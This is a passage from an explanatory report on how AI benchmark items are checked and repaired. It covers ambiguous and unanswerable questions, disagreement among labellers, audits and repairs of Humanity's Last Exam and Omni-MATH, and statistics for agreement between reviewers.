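Withholding the image also can't show that the image supports the answer. Like the filters for hard questions in SimpleQA Verified and GPQA, this filter tends to keep items with a wrong reference answer. It also tends to keep items with an unreadable image. If 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong reference answer, and the filter removes 40% of the other items but none of those 50, the share with a wrong answer rises from 5% to 8.1% (50 of 620). Reviewers should therefore check visual support after the filter has run, even if they checked it before.

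### Should a benchmark drop redundant images?

People often send images that their questions don't strictly need. Someone may type out an error message and attach a screenshot of it, or name a plant and include a photograph. A benchmark without such questions no longer resembles what people ask, and its scores may poorly predict how well an assistant would serve them.

This objection holds for benchmarks that claim to measure everyday usefulness. *TRIAD* does not claim to. Kang and colleagues call it a diagnostic test and advise against using it in place of broader evaluations. *MERRIN* is less clear-cut, because its questions are supposed to read like real searches. But its reviewers removed questions that could be answered from text and questions that ChatGPT consistently got right, so the best agent's score of 40.1% is little guide to how many ordinary questions it could answer.

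Keeping redundant images without labeling them can also hide differences in how well models use images. Suppose 70% of a benchmark's items have redundant images. One model nearly ignores images, and gets 90% of those items right but only 20% of the items that need the image. Another gets 75% and 55%. Both score 69% overall, although only the second is much use to someone who needs help with a photograph.

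Developers can avoid both problems by using the necessity check to sort items instead of deleting them. They can then report separate scores for items that need the image and items that don't, and weight the two to match real use if they know how often people send redundant images. Redundant items also let developers test whether an irrelevant or misleading image makes a model fail a question it would have answered correctly from the text alone, which they can't do with a filtered benchmark.

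## How are ambiguous and ill-posed questions found and handled?

An item with a good source and a sharp image can still be ill-posed, meaning that its question has no single answer a solver could determine. Ill-posed questions are very common among those not written for a test. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, taken from a benchmark that assumed each had one answer. In the parts of the data that the researchers checked most carefully, more than half of the questions had at least two valid answers.

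### Telling the kinds apart

| Kind | Example | How a reviewer recognizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" (A father and son with that name both played football.) | She can list the possible readings, and they have different answers |
| Underspecified | "What is the perimeter of a rectangle that is 6 cm long?" | There is one reading, but a solver needs a fact that isn't there |
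| Contradictory | "A triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 8. What is its area?" | The question's own conditions can't all be true |
| False premise | "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" | The question assumes something untrue |
| Answer changes with time | "When does the new *Family Guy* season come out?" | The answer depends on when someone asks |
| No listed option correct | "Which of these numbers is prime: 21, 27, 33 or 39?" | The question is clear, but every option is wrong |

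A reviewer can go through the kinds in this order:

1. Write down what the question takes for granted. If any of it is untrue, the question has a false premise. If its conditions conflict with each other, it is contradictory.
2. Restate the question in full, including who, where and in what unit. If there are several reasonable ways to do this and they lead to different answers, the question is ambiguous.
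3. Consider whether the answer was different a year ago or could be different next year. If so, the question needs a date.
4. List what a solver needs, and check that the item supplies it or that a solver could be expected to know it. If not, the question is underspecified.
5. Solve the question, then look at the options. If none of them matches, either the options are wrong or the reviewer is, and an adjudicator should decide.

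The question "When did the *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* movie come out?" passes the first step but not the second, because "come out" could refer to the film's London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its opening in British and American cinemas on 16 November. Few reviewers would notice this without looking the film up. Min and colleagues found that many ambiguities become apparent only after some research.

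Another question is "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" The accompanying text says the troops left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee, retreated to Jacksonville and held it for the rest of the war. They never left for good, so the question fails at the first step. A hurried reviewer might still approve "Olustee" because the text mentions a departure and a battle.

The third question is "A train leaves at 9:00 and travels at 80 km/h. When does it arrive?" It assumes nothing false, has one reading and doesn't depend on the date, but it fails at the fourth step because the distance is missing.

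Some questions fit more than one category, but this rarely matters if the reviewer also writes down what is wrong. A bigger problem is that reviewers miss valid readings. When two of Min and colleagues' workers separately searched Wikipedia for every valid answer to the same question, their lists had an average F1 of only 60.8 out of 100. (F1 is 100 when two lists match exactly and falls when either contains an answer that the other lacks.) If one reviewer doesn't think of a second reading, that is therefore only weak evidence that the question has just one.

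### Collecting the flags

Reviewers can report a problem in several ways. An "invalid" button is quick to use and produces reports that are easy to count, but the author doesn't learn what to fix. Reviewers can explain the problem in a free-text box, but someone has to read all the comments. A severity scale can separate awkward wording from missing information that makes a question unusable. For SWE-bench Verified, for example, engineers rated how underspecified each coding task was from 0 to 3. A scale works only if the developers define each level and decide in advance at which levels they will remove an item.

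In *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of flag. Their benchmark, MIMO-Bench, has 3,802 questions about crowded scenes. An object has an average of 47.7 others of the same type around it, so "the bottle" does not identify a particular one. The questions have to use descriptions such as "the blue handled bottle placed on the topmost shelf of the rightmost steel rack", and a description this long can easily fit two objects or none.

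Before answering, annotators read each description, decided which object it meant, and only then displayed a box around the intended object. They flagged the description if the box was around a different object or if they couldn't decide. As in the attribution test by Rashkin and colleagues, people judged the wording before they saw its intended meaning. Annotators flagged 6.91% of the descriptions. The team revised these and sent the whole set back for checking, and disagreement then fell to 2%. The team discarded the descriptions still in dispute.

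Annotators who accepted a description went on to the question, where they had four other ways to avoid a forced answer:

- "Unsure" meant that the annotator wasn't confident of the answer.
- "Invalid" meant that the question made no sense for that object, or gave away its own answer.
- "Unanswerable" meant that the image didn't show the relevant part or property.
- "None of the above" meant that the right answer was missing from the options, and the annotator then suggested one. If a second person agreed, the team added it to the list.

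Annotators could also leave a question blank, but the instructions allowed this only when the answer wasn't visible or clear. A blank doesn't record a reason, so nobody can check whether annotators also skipped questions that were merely hard.

The counting questions had an extra check. They come in groups, with one question about the whole image and others about parts of it, and the counts for the parts have to add up to the total. Suppose an annotator counts 11 throw pillows in a room but only six on the purple sofa and four on the striped armchair. She may have miscounted, or there may be a pillow on the floor that no question covers, or a second armchair that fits the description. The mismatch doesn't show which question is wrong, so the whole group goes back for revision, and two annotators review it together. The check misses errors that cancel out, such as a pillow counted on the wrong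 seat.

Nine people did all the annotation, though none of them verified their own answers. Six people from outside this group later answered 89.3% of the questions about objects' properties in real photographs correctly. Many of their errors were probably careless mistakes caused by crowded pictures, but some may have come from descriptions that were clear only to the nine annotators.

Models' answers can also reveal ill-posed questions. *BEAR-Bench* (Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer questions about business and scientific documents. The team flagged an item if at least three models gave the same answer and the automatic grader marked it wrong. Human reviewers found that 99% of the flagged items had a wrong or ambiguous reference answer, and the team excluded every flagged item. But in a random sample of the remaining items, only 84.4% of the reference answers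 and 90.9% of the questions passed a quality check. This filter can easily miss an ambiguous question, because models that read it differently won't give the same answer.

### What to do with a flagged question

| Remedy | Main cost | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Fewer items, and possibly a less realistic mix | Items are cheap to replace, or nobody can repair them |
| Rewrite it | Another round of review, and sometimes an easier question | Someone knows what the author meant |
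| Accept several answers | A search for every valid answer | There are only a few readings |
| Keep it with a tag | Users have to notice the tag and act on it | The item is still useful for some purpose |
| Make "unanswerable" the correct answer | Proof that there is no answer | The solver works from a fixed text or image |

Deleting ambiguous questions is the simplest remedy, but it would have removed over half of Min and colleagues' questions. The remaining questions would have been less ambiguous than the ones people ask.

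An ambiguous question can be rewritten instead of discarded. Min and colleagues give the example of a question asking in which season of *Grey's Anatomy* Meredith and Derek get married. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, so adding "legally" makes the question clear, but also easier, because solvers no longer have to discover that there were two weddings. Sometimes nobody knows what a question meant. According to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), annotators marked 14% of the questions in Natural Questions, the Google collection that Min and colleagues drew on, as bad. The paper describes invalid questions as ones where a reader can only vaguely guess the intent.

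**Accepting several answers.** *AmbigQA* is the origin of this approach. Workers listed every plausible answer and paired each one with a minimal rewrite of the question that has only that answer. For most of the data used for testing, two people did this independently and a third checked and combined their lists. A model then has to find all the answers. If it gives only 16 November for the *Harry Potter* film, everything it says is correct (a precision of 1), but it has found only half of the answers (a recall of 0.5), so its F1 is

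2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

A more lenient grader could give full credit for either date, which would suit a benchmark that tests knowledge rather than the ability to spot ambiguity.

Lists of a question's possible readings and their answers can become too long, and they can contain errors. For questions like the one about *Family Guy*, Min and colleagues limited workers to the three most recent events before 2018 to keep the lists manageable. *ASQA* (2022), which built on the same data, found up to 46 readings for a single question and dropped the 417 questions with more than six. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) re-examined some of the lists and found extra answers that were valid only if the question was changed. Other lists lacked a valid reading or included a wrong answer. To get a reliable set, the project checked and repaired the lists by hand, and ended up with 100 questions,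 96 of them from *AmbigQA*.

Some datasets keep unanswerable questions and tag them. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) collected 31,173 questions that blind people asked about photos they took with their phones, without being able to check whether a label was in focus or a finger was covering the lens. Ten crowdworkers answered each question, and they could respond "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor or "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the responses were one of these two. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) notes that other researchers had to add such questions to their datasets deliberately. In VizWiz they are part of what users need help with, so deleting them would have defeated the dataset's purpose.

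The tags also allow separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions. One model trained on VizWiz scored 46.5% overall, which overstates its skill at answering questions because about 60% of that credit came from unanswerable ones. The model scored 80.5% on unanswerable questions, which made up 34.6% of the data in this breakdown, and 26.4% on the largest group of answerable ones.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced "unanswerable" as a correct answer on a large scale with SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to an older reading test. Crowdworkers wrote questions that seemed relevant to a paragraph but couldn't be answered from it, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. On these questions, a model gets full credit for declining to answer and none for anything else. The best model scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, while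 people scored 89.5. The same type of model had scored 85.8 on the original test, where every question had an answer.

This remedy needs a fixed source. "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" is unanswerable from a paragraph that only names the bacterium as the cause of the Black Death, but anyone with an encyclopedia can answer it. People still make mistakes about what a paragraph leaves out. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the "unanswerable" questions, seven had an answer, and a model that gave it would have lost credit. Developers also have to balance answerable and unanswerable questions. About half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always declines to answer scores 48.9.

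### Omni-MATH-2

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 competition math problems, collected mostly from contest pages and forums. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision, Omni-MATH-2, that combines rewriting with tagging. A mathematician read every problem twice, checking whether a solver had the necessary information and whether a grader could compare the result with a stored answer. The edits, made to 647 problems (14.6%), range from fixing formatting to restoring missing information from the original contest.

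It also has tags on 247 problems (5.6%). Some problems have more than one:

- 61 depend on an image.
- 115 ask for a proof, though the stored answer is often just a phrase such as "Proven".
- 54 ask for an estimate, which the contest would have scored by how close it was.
- 25 carry the tag "should delete" because they are empty, duplicated or otherwise hopeless. One asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem at a certain 2023 contest. (GPT-5 answered it correctly, which suggests that it had seen the contest in training.)

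Leaving out the tagged problems gives a filtered set of 4,181.

When a benchmark treats ill-posed questions as ordinary ones, automatic judges can deny credit to responses that deserve it, as the tagged problems show. GPT-5 correctly pointed out that information was missing in 28 of the 61 image problems, but one judge, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 responses wrong, and another, Omni-Judge, marked 27 wrong. On an estimation problem whose exact answer is 130,348, GPT-5 answered 143,498. The contest's formula would have given this answer 18.44 points out of 25, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong.

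However, removing these problems did not make the scores reliable. Ballon and colleagues had five models solve the filtered set and graded the same responses with both judges.

| Model | Score and rank, GPT-5 mini as judge | Score and rank, Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.93% (1st) | 83.43% (3rd) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.87% (2nd) | 86.99% (1st) |
| GPT-5 | 84.53% (3rd) | 83.47% (2nd) |
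| DeepSeek v3.2 | 82.95% (4th) | 77.45% (4th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.29% (5th) | 74.93% (5th) |

Changing the judge raised Gemini's score by 6.5 points and moved it into first place, but hardly changed Kimi's score. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 responses on which the judges disagreed. Excluding faulty problems, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the sample, usually because it marked equivalent forms of the correct answer as wrong. In one case it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the stored answer was 1/2 + √93/6. The mathematicians examined only GPT-5 responses, so the percentage may differ for the other models.

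Of those 100 disagreements, 14 involved a faulty problem that was still in the filtered set. The sample came from disputed responses, so 14% is not the rate for the whole set. Eleven of the faulty problems had wrong or incomplete reference answers, which weren't checked in the revision. The other three were ill-posed. A mathematician had read them twice without noticing anything wrong, and the ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve them. This is a good reason to have reviewers solve a question before they declare it well-posed.

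### Is disagreement always a fault?

Most of these methods treat disagreement between reviewers as a sign that something is wrong. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that this is often a mistake. People can give different labels because someone made an error or because several labels are plausible. Plank calls the second case "human label variation". Questions such as "Is this comment toxic?" often have no single correct answer, unlike "What is the capital of Italy?"

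Researchers who want to resolve disagreement take a majority vote or delete the disputed items. A grader has to mark responses right or wrong, and if careful people can't agree on an answer, a model's score on that item is partly luck. Critics object that under a majority vote, a model can lose credit for a view that nearly half of people hold, and that deleting disputed items leaves only the obvious ones.

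Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, tested how much disagreement remains when many more people label each example. The task is to decide whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short context. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples from three older benchmarks. For two of these, they chose examples on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old label for 25% and 32% of those examples, or about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from. In the third benchmark, they relabeled every example, and the majority label differed from the old one for 11%.

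Two examples show why five labels aren't enough. In one, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. In the other, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Each originally received three votes for "definitely correct" and two for "neither". With 100 new labels, the parachute example split 50 to 50, but the headphones example went 93 to 7 for "neither".

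Careless mistakes could easily explain a minority of 7%, but not one of 50%. Nie and colleagues couldn't use agreement to measure label quality because they were studying disagreement. Instead, they mixed in examples on which more than 95% of people had agreed, and blocked annotators who got too many of these wrong. The remaining annotators averaged about 92% accuracy on these examples, so roughly 8% of their labels were wrong even when the answer was clear.

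Models did almost perfectly on the examples where people agreed and barely better than chance where they didn't. Nie and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human labels. Another option could be to delete the disputed examples, because the scores on them measure so little. The gap between a model's probabilities and the human labels can be measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × ln(p/q) over the possible labels, where p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the probability the model gives it. For the parachute example, a model that gives "definitely correct" 95% and "neither" 5% has a divergence of 0.83, and one that gives them 55% and 45% has a divergence of 0.005. Ordinary grading would give both models the same mark, since both favor "definitely correct".

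Estimating the spread of opinion on a question takes many labels. Nie and colleagues paid up to about 5 cents per label, or $5 for 100 labels on one example. At GPQA's figures of 15 minutes per check and almost $100 an hour, 100 expert opinions on one question would cost about $2,500.

The case for resolving disagreement is stronger for questions about facts, calculations and charts. If 30% of reviewers think the North shop sold 6 more bicycles instead of 600, they overlooked the caption, and the answer key shouldn't preserve their mistake. The spread of answers is also of little use when a question is contradictory, is underspecified or has no correct option, because it mostly reflects how people guess. Disagreement over an ambiguous question of fact is informative, but a list of the readings and their answers is more useful than the percentage of people who thought of each reading.

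Plank's argument is strongest for questions that ask for a judgment, such as whether a comment is toxic or what a listener would conclude from an indirect reply. Better wording won't make people agree about these, and a benchmark that keeps only the unanimous cases can't be used to measure how a model handles the rest. The argument applies less clearly to disputes among experts. If doctors disagree about a treatment, the spread of their opinions is useful to know but doesn't establish who is right, so a tag such as HLE-Verified's "uncertain" is safer than a majority vote.

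Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation remains unsolved. One practical approach is to show reviewers each other's reasons. Someone who overlooked a caption will usually admit it, and two people who read a question differently will realize they were answering different questions. If reviewers understand each other and still disagree, the disagreement probably reflects real variation. Developers should save the original labels before this discussion, and Plank urges them to publish those labels, even if only for a small part of the data.

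## How are faulty items repaired after release?

Correcting a faulty item after a benchmark's release makes scores published before the correction hard to compare with later ones. The repair of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is unusually well documented. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released HLE in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, 41% of which are in mathematics. Since its release, one outside group has audited part of it, and another has rewritten a large share of it.

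### The original review

Before human review, contributors to HLE tested each question on several leading AI models. A question advanced only if every model answered incorrectly, though one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, in case it had guessed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam team's paper in *Nature*, reports more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions for human review.

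Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded the questions against a rubric. In the first round, each question got one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, organizers and expert reviewers decided which of the better questions to include. Every question came with a worked solution, but reviewers had little time to check it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, preprint version) reports that they were told to spend three to five minutes on a question and didn't have to verify an answer if that would take more than five. A question could therefore enter HLE without anyone but its author having worked out the answer. GPQA's expert reviewers had about 15 minutes and had to answer the question themselves.

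Quick checks are especially risky after a filter like this one, which tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers. If the reference answer had been wrong in only 3% of the 70,000 attempts, and no model had matched those wrong answers, all 2,100 would have passed the filter and made up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. The effect would be smaller if many attempts were new versions of the same question.

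The rewards also did little to discourage mistakes. The organizers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 questions they judged best and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. GPQA's bonuses, by contrast, gave question writers a reason to double-check their answers.

After the release, Scale AI announced a "bug bounty" for people who reported significant errors. The organizers checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author where appropriate. A bounty can lead to many corrections, but it can't show how many faults remain, because people report faults only in the questions they happen to read.

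### FutureHouse's audit and the reply

In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published research. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading and released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

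The exam's team replied with its own estimates. Before the release, it had twice recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve a sample of questions. When a student reported an error, the organizers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. After the first sample, the team looked for similar faults in the rest of the exam and removed or revised those questions. It then drew a new sample and estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%. Each sample had 200 questions according to the *Nature* account, but 300 according to Phan and colleagues. With either size, the true rate could easily be between about 11% and 20%.

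The team also reports a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as faulty. Most of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how expert judgments were combined rather than from different opinions about the questions.

The exam's team argues against relying on a single reviewer for three reasons. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or basic concept that confirmed an answer but that the others had missed. Some questions draw on the contributor's own experiments, so an outsider may find nothing in the literature to support the answer. In some multiple-choice questions, the correct answer is only the most plausible of the options, but outside reviewers looked for sources that would establish an answer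 without the options.

The argument about missed papers is good because one expert's disagreement with a reference answer is weak evidence against it. The argument about unpublished experiments is less reassuring. Such an answer may be true, but if no other expert can confirm it, users of the benchmark have to take the author's word for it. The team's own disagreement rate of 18% is already nearly one answer in five, and discussion with the question authors could have made it too low, because they know their own questions best and have a reason to defend them.

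### How *HLE-Verified* sorted the questions

In February 2026, a team from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, including its Qwen model developers, published *HLE-Verified*, which repairs the exam instead of only estimating its error rate. The first stage decided which items could stay as they were:

1. Outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the worked solution separately, and wrote short notes.
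2. Several leading models tried each question eight times. Another model extracted their final answers and compared them with the reference answer, ignoring differences in format.
3. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence. They kept an item only if the problem and the answer both seemed sound and they saw no serious risk of ambiguity.

If strong models failed an item on every attempt, the experts could recheck the item for a wrong reference answer or a missing condition. The team did not treat agreement among the models as proof that an answer was right. A flawed worked solution did not automatically disqualify an item, because graders use only the final answer.

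Only 668 of the 2,500 items passed this stage, but the other 73% are not necessarily faulty. The team made the rule strict because it considered approving a flawed item worse than holding back a sound one.

### How the repairs worked

The second stage covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where other experts can usually reproduce an answer. Two teams of outside experts independently proposed repairs for each flawed item. They corrected the problem first, then the worked solution and then the answer, and recorded their changes. This order makes sense because the answer depends on exactly what the problem asks. Repairs had to preserve what the question was meant to test, and if a team couldn't do that, it marked the item as beyond repair.

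Models could also propose repairs. One prompt gave a model the problem, the original answer and solution, and earlier models' responses, and asked for a corrected answer, or none if the model was unsure. Another prompt called the model the "final adjudicator" and told it to choose one of three candidate repairs or reject them all. According to the paper, internal experts made the final decision, selecting one version or combining several with as few edits as possible. However, the model's choice could have influenced them if they saw it first.

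| Outcome | Items | Share of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Kept without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised, with a change to the problem or answer | 624 | 25% |
| Revised, with a change only to the worked solution | 519 | 21% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The paper's headline figure of 1,143 revised items combines the two middle rows. For 519 of these items, only the worked solution changed, which helps anyone who studies or trains on the solutions but doesn't affect a model's score. The other 624 better indicate how much of the exam the team thought was faulty in a way that matters for grading. They make up 25% of the exam, more than the 15.4% that the exam's own team estimated, even before counting any faults among the uncertain items. Some of the 624 changes corrected only notation or formatting, which may explain part of the difference.

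Items are uncertain if the team couldn't settle them without unusual assumptions, an authoritative source or a specialist it didn't have, or if experts continued to disagree about them. Each has labels for the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Many were probably uncertain because of their subject, since the repair stage didn't cover humanities and social science, engineering, or miscellaneous subjects, which make up about 22% of HLE (550 questions).

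### What kinds of fault did they find?

The team sorted the faults into 19 types.

| Part of the item | Types of fault |
|---|---|
| Problem (5 types) | Ambiguous or contradictory wording; incorrect facts; missing information; conflict with accepted theory; notation that changes the meaning |
| Worked solution (10 types) | Unnecessary steps; circular reasoning; conflict with established facts; logical contradictions; a rule applied where it doesn't hold; unjustified certainty; missing assumptions; subtle errors in reasoning that looks correct; different methods that lead to different results; notation that changes the meaning |
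| Answer (4 types) | Incorrect; incomplete; ambiguous or impossible to verify; badly formatted |

About 90% of the faults in answers were plain errors. The share was 97% in biology and medicine but about 70% in chemistry, where format and notation faults were more common. Notation accounted for over 90% of the faults in computer science problems. Worked solutions more often left out an assumption or a step than contained a logical fallacy.

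Experts also reached decisions more easily in some subjects than in others. Among the mathematics and biomedical items that failed the first stage, over 90% of the problem statements were valid, but 35% to 40% of the answers were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, only about a third of the answers were clearly valid, and experts marked many of the others as uncertain. Mathematicians can often show that an answer is wrong and replace it, whereas engineers may first need to know which convention the question's author intended, and the question may not specify one.

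### A debatable repair and some easier ones

One of the repaired questions is about speculative decoding, a way to make a language model faster. A smaller "draft" model proposes the next piece of text, t, and the main "target" model accepts it with probability

r = min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t))

where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities that the two models assign to t. The question describes a sanity check in which the same model plays both parts, and asks for the expected acceptance rate. The original answer was that the rate should be less than 1, because graphics chips use different routines for the two roles and produce slightly different numbers. The repair team considered this a quirk of the hardware and not a property of the algorithm. In theory the two probabilities are equal, so the team changed the answer to exactly 1.

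The correction is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer. People run sanity checks on real chips, where the measured rate may well fall slightly below 1, and HLE deliberately includes questions that draw on hands-on experience. The team recorded faults in the worked solution and the answer but not in the problem. Adding "assuming exact arithmetic" to the question would have removed the doubt.

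Other repairs are less open to dispute. One medical question describes a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the muscles that move the eye. The original answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The team changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve originates. In a mathematics question, the reference answer was a general formula, and working out small cases one by one showed that it was wrong. A chemistry question gave incorrect molecular masses, so its proteins and lipids couldn't add up to the required total. The team corrected the masses in the question.

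### Effect on scores

*HLE-Verified* tested seven models on the text-only items before and after the repairs, averaging five runs per model. In this table, "repaired items" are the 572 text-only items whose problem or answer changed.

| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Repaired items, before | Repaired items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
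| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points on the full set and 30 to 40 points on the repaired items. The models kept the same order on the full set, except that the repairs broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen. On the repaired items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, though its lead of about two points could be due to chance because there are so few items.

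The models' measured calibration also improved on the repaired items. In HLE, models state their confidence in each answer, and calibration error measures how far that confidence is from their actual accuracy. GPT-5.2's calibration error on these items fell from 63 to 28. But an overconfident model's calibration error falls whenever graders accept more of its answers, so the improvement isn't separate evidence that the new answers are right. For every model, the fall in calibration error on these items was within about three points of the rise in accuracy.

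A better test is the models' confidence alone, which doesn't depend on the reference answer. On items with a faulty problem statement, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair, while it barely changed on the full set. This suggests that the repairs made those questions clearer. It also means that the models had been almost as confident about some of the faulty versions, so low confidence isn't a reliable way to find bad questions.

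### Do the gains show that the repairs are right?

The team takes the large gains as a sign that faulty items had made the models look less capable than they are. That is probably true of many items, but low scores before the repairs were to be expected because the team chose items with a faulty problem or answer. Scores would also have risen if the team had replaced each reference answer with the models' most common response, whether or not it was correct.

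Before the repairs, Grok did worse on the items that the team later repaired than on the rest of HLE's text-only questions. About 14% of HLE's questions need an image, so roughly 2,150 don't. Grok got 19.9% of those right, or about 429. It got only 47 of the 572 later-repaired items right (8%), so it must have got about 382 of the other 1,578 right (24%). The table shows the same calculation for four of the models.

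| Model | Items with the original problem and answer | Repaired items, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24% | 43% |

Three of these models did much better on the repaired items than on the others. The team used the models' responses as evidence for the new answers, and one worrying explanation is that this biased those answers toward the ones models tend to give. If so, the scores are too high.

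The larger gains for weaker models in the table may also have a harmless explanation. Easy questions could get past HLE's original filter mainly when their reference answers were wrong. Correcting those answers leaves easy questions in a hard exam, which would help weaker models most. Wrong reference answers that remain among the other items could also widen the gap.

The scores can't show how much each explanation contributes. To find out, someone could give a random sample of the repaired questions to specialists who haven't seen the old answer, the new one or any model's response. If the specialists reached the new answers about as often as they reached the answers to the 668 unchanged questions, the repairs would be much more convincing.

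Alibaba also has a commercial interest in the results, since it develops Qwen, one of the seven models in the table. Qwen's gain of 8.2 points on the full set was the third smallest, and its gain on the repaired items was about average. There is no sign that the repairs favored Qwen, though a small advantage would be hard to detect.

The 689 uncertain items are a bigger limitation for anyone who uses the new scores. The gains on the full set are close to what the repaired items alone would produce. For example, GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired items, which make up 572 of about 2,150. That would raise its overall score by 10.1 points, and the reported rise was 9.95. This suggests that the uncertain items remain in the full set with their original answers. If so, a score on the "verified" full set still depends partly on answers that nobody could verify. A separate score on the 1,811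 decided items would avoid this, but it would give less weight to the humanities and engineering.

### Repair or delete?

Repair brought the total in *HLE-Verified* to 1,811 items. Deleting the doubtful items would have been simpler, but keeping only those with a confirmed original problem and answer would have left 1,187: the 668 unchanged items and the 519 with changes only to the worked solution. Repair therefore preserved a substantial amount of work by the nearly 1,000 experts who wrote the exam.

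Some projects correct some faulty items and remove others. GAIA is a set of research tasks for AI assistants, and *GAIA-Verified* is a corrected version of its 165 validation tasks. *GAIA-Verified* found 27 defective tasks, corrected wrong reference answers in nine, and removed the other 18 because they couldn't be salvaged. Correcting an answer is safe when the question is clear and anyone can check the new answer.

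Repair can also change how hard a benchmark is. Judging from the calculation above, Grok would have scored about 24% if the 572 repaired items had been deleted, compared with 29% after repair. Gemini would have scored 48% either way. Developers who want to keep a benchmark difficult could rerun the original filter on the repaired questions, using the corrected answers, and move the easy ones to a separate set.

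However developers repair a benchmark, they need to give each version a distinct name or date. Otherwise, someone could mistake the difference between Gemini's 40.4% on the original exam and its 48.2% on the repaired one for progress in AI. The need will grow with HLE-Rolling, a version the exam's team plans to update regularly with corrections and new questions.

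## How far do reviewers agree, and what does their agreement show?

Many benchmark papers report how often their reviewers agreed as evidence that the checks worked. This figure can mislead, because two reviewers who approve nearly every question will agree nearly all the time, even if they never flag the same one. Most papers therefore report a statistic that compares the reviewers' agreement with the agreement expected by chance, but these statistics also have problems.

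### How the statistics work

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two reviewers gave the same label. Klie and colleagues advise against reporting it alone, partly because it depends on the number of labels. Two people guessing at random agree half the time with two labels and a quarter of the time with four. In Klie and colleagues' survey, about 11% of the papers that reported agreement gave only percent agreement.

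The usual alternatives all have the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is the amount that chance would produce. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. The statistics differ in how they calculate expected agreement and in what data they can handle.

| Statistic | When it applies | Where expected agreement comes from |
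|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two reviewers label every item | How often each reviewer uses each label |
| Fleiss' kappa | Every item has the same number of labels, from reviewers who vary between items | How often all the reviewers together use each label |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Some labels are missing, the number of reviewers varies, or the labels form a scale | As for Fleiss' kappa, with a small correction for sample size |

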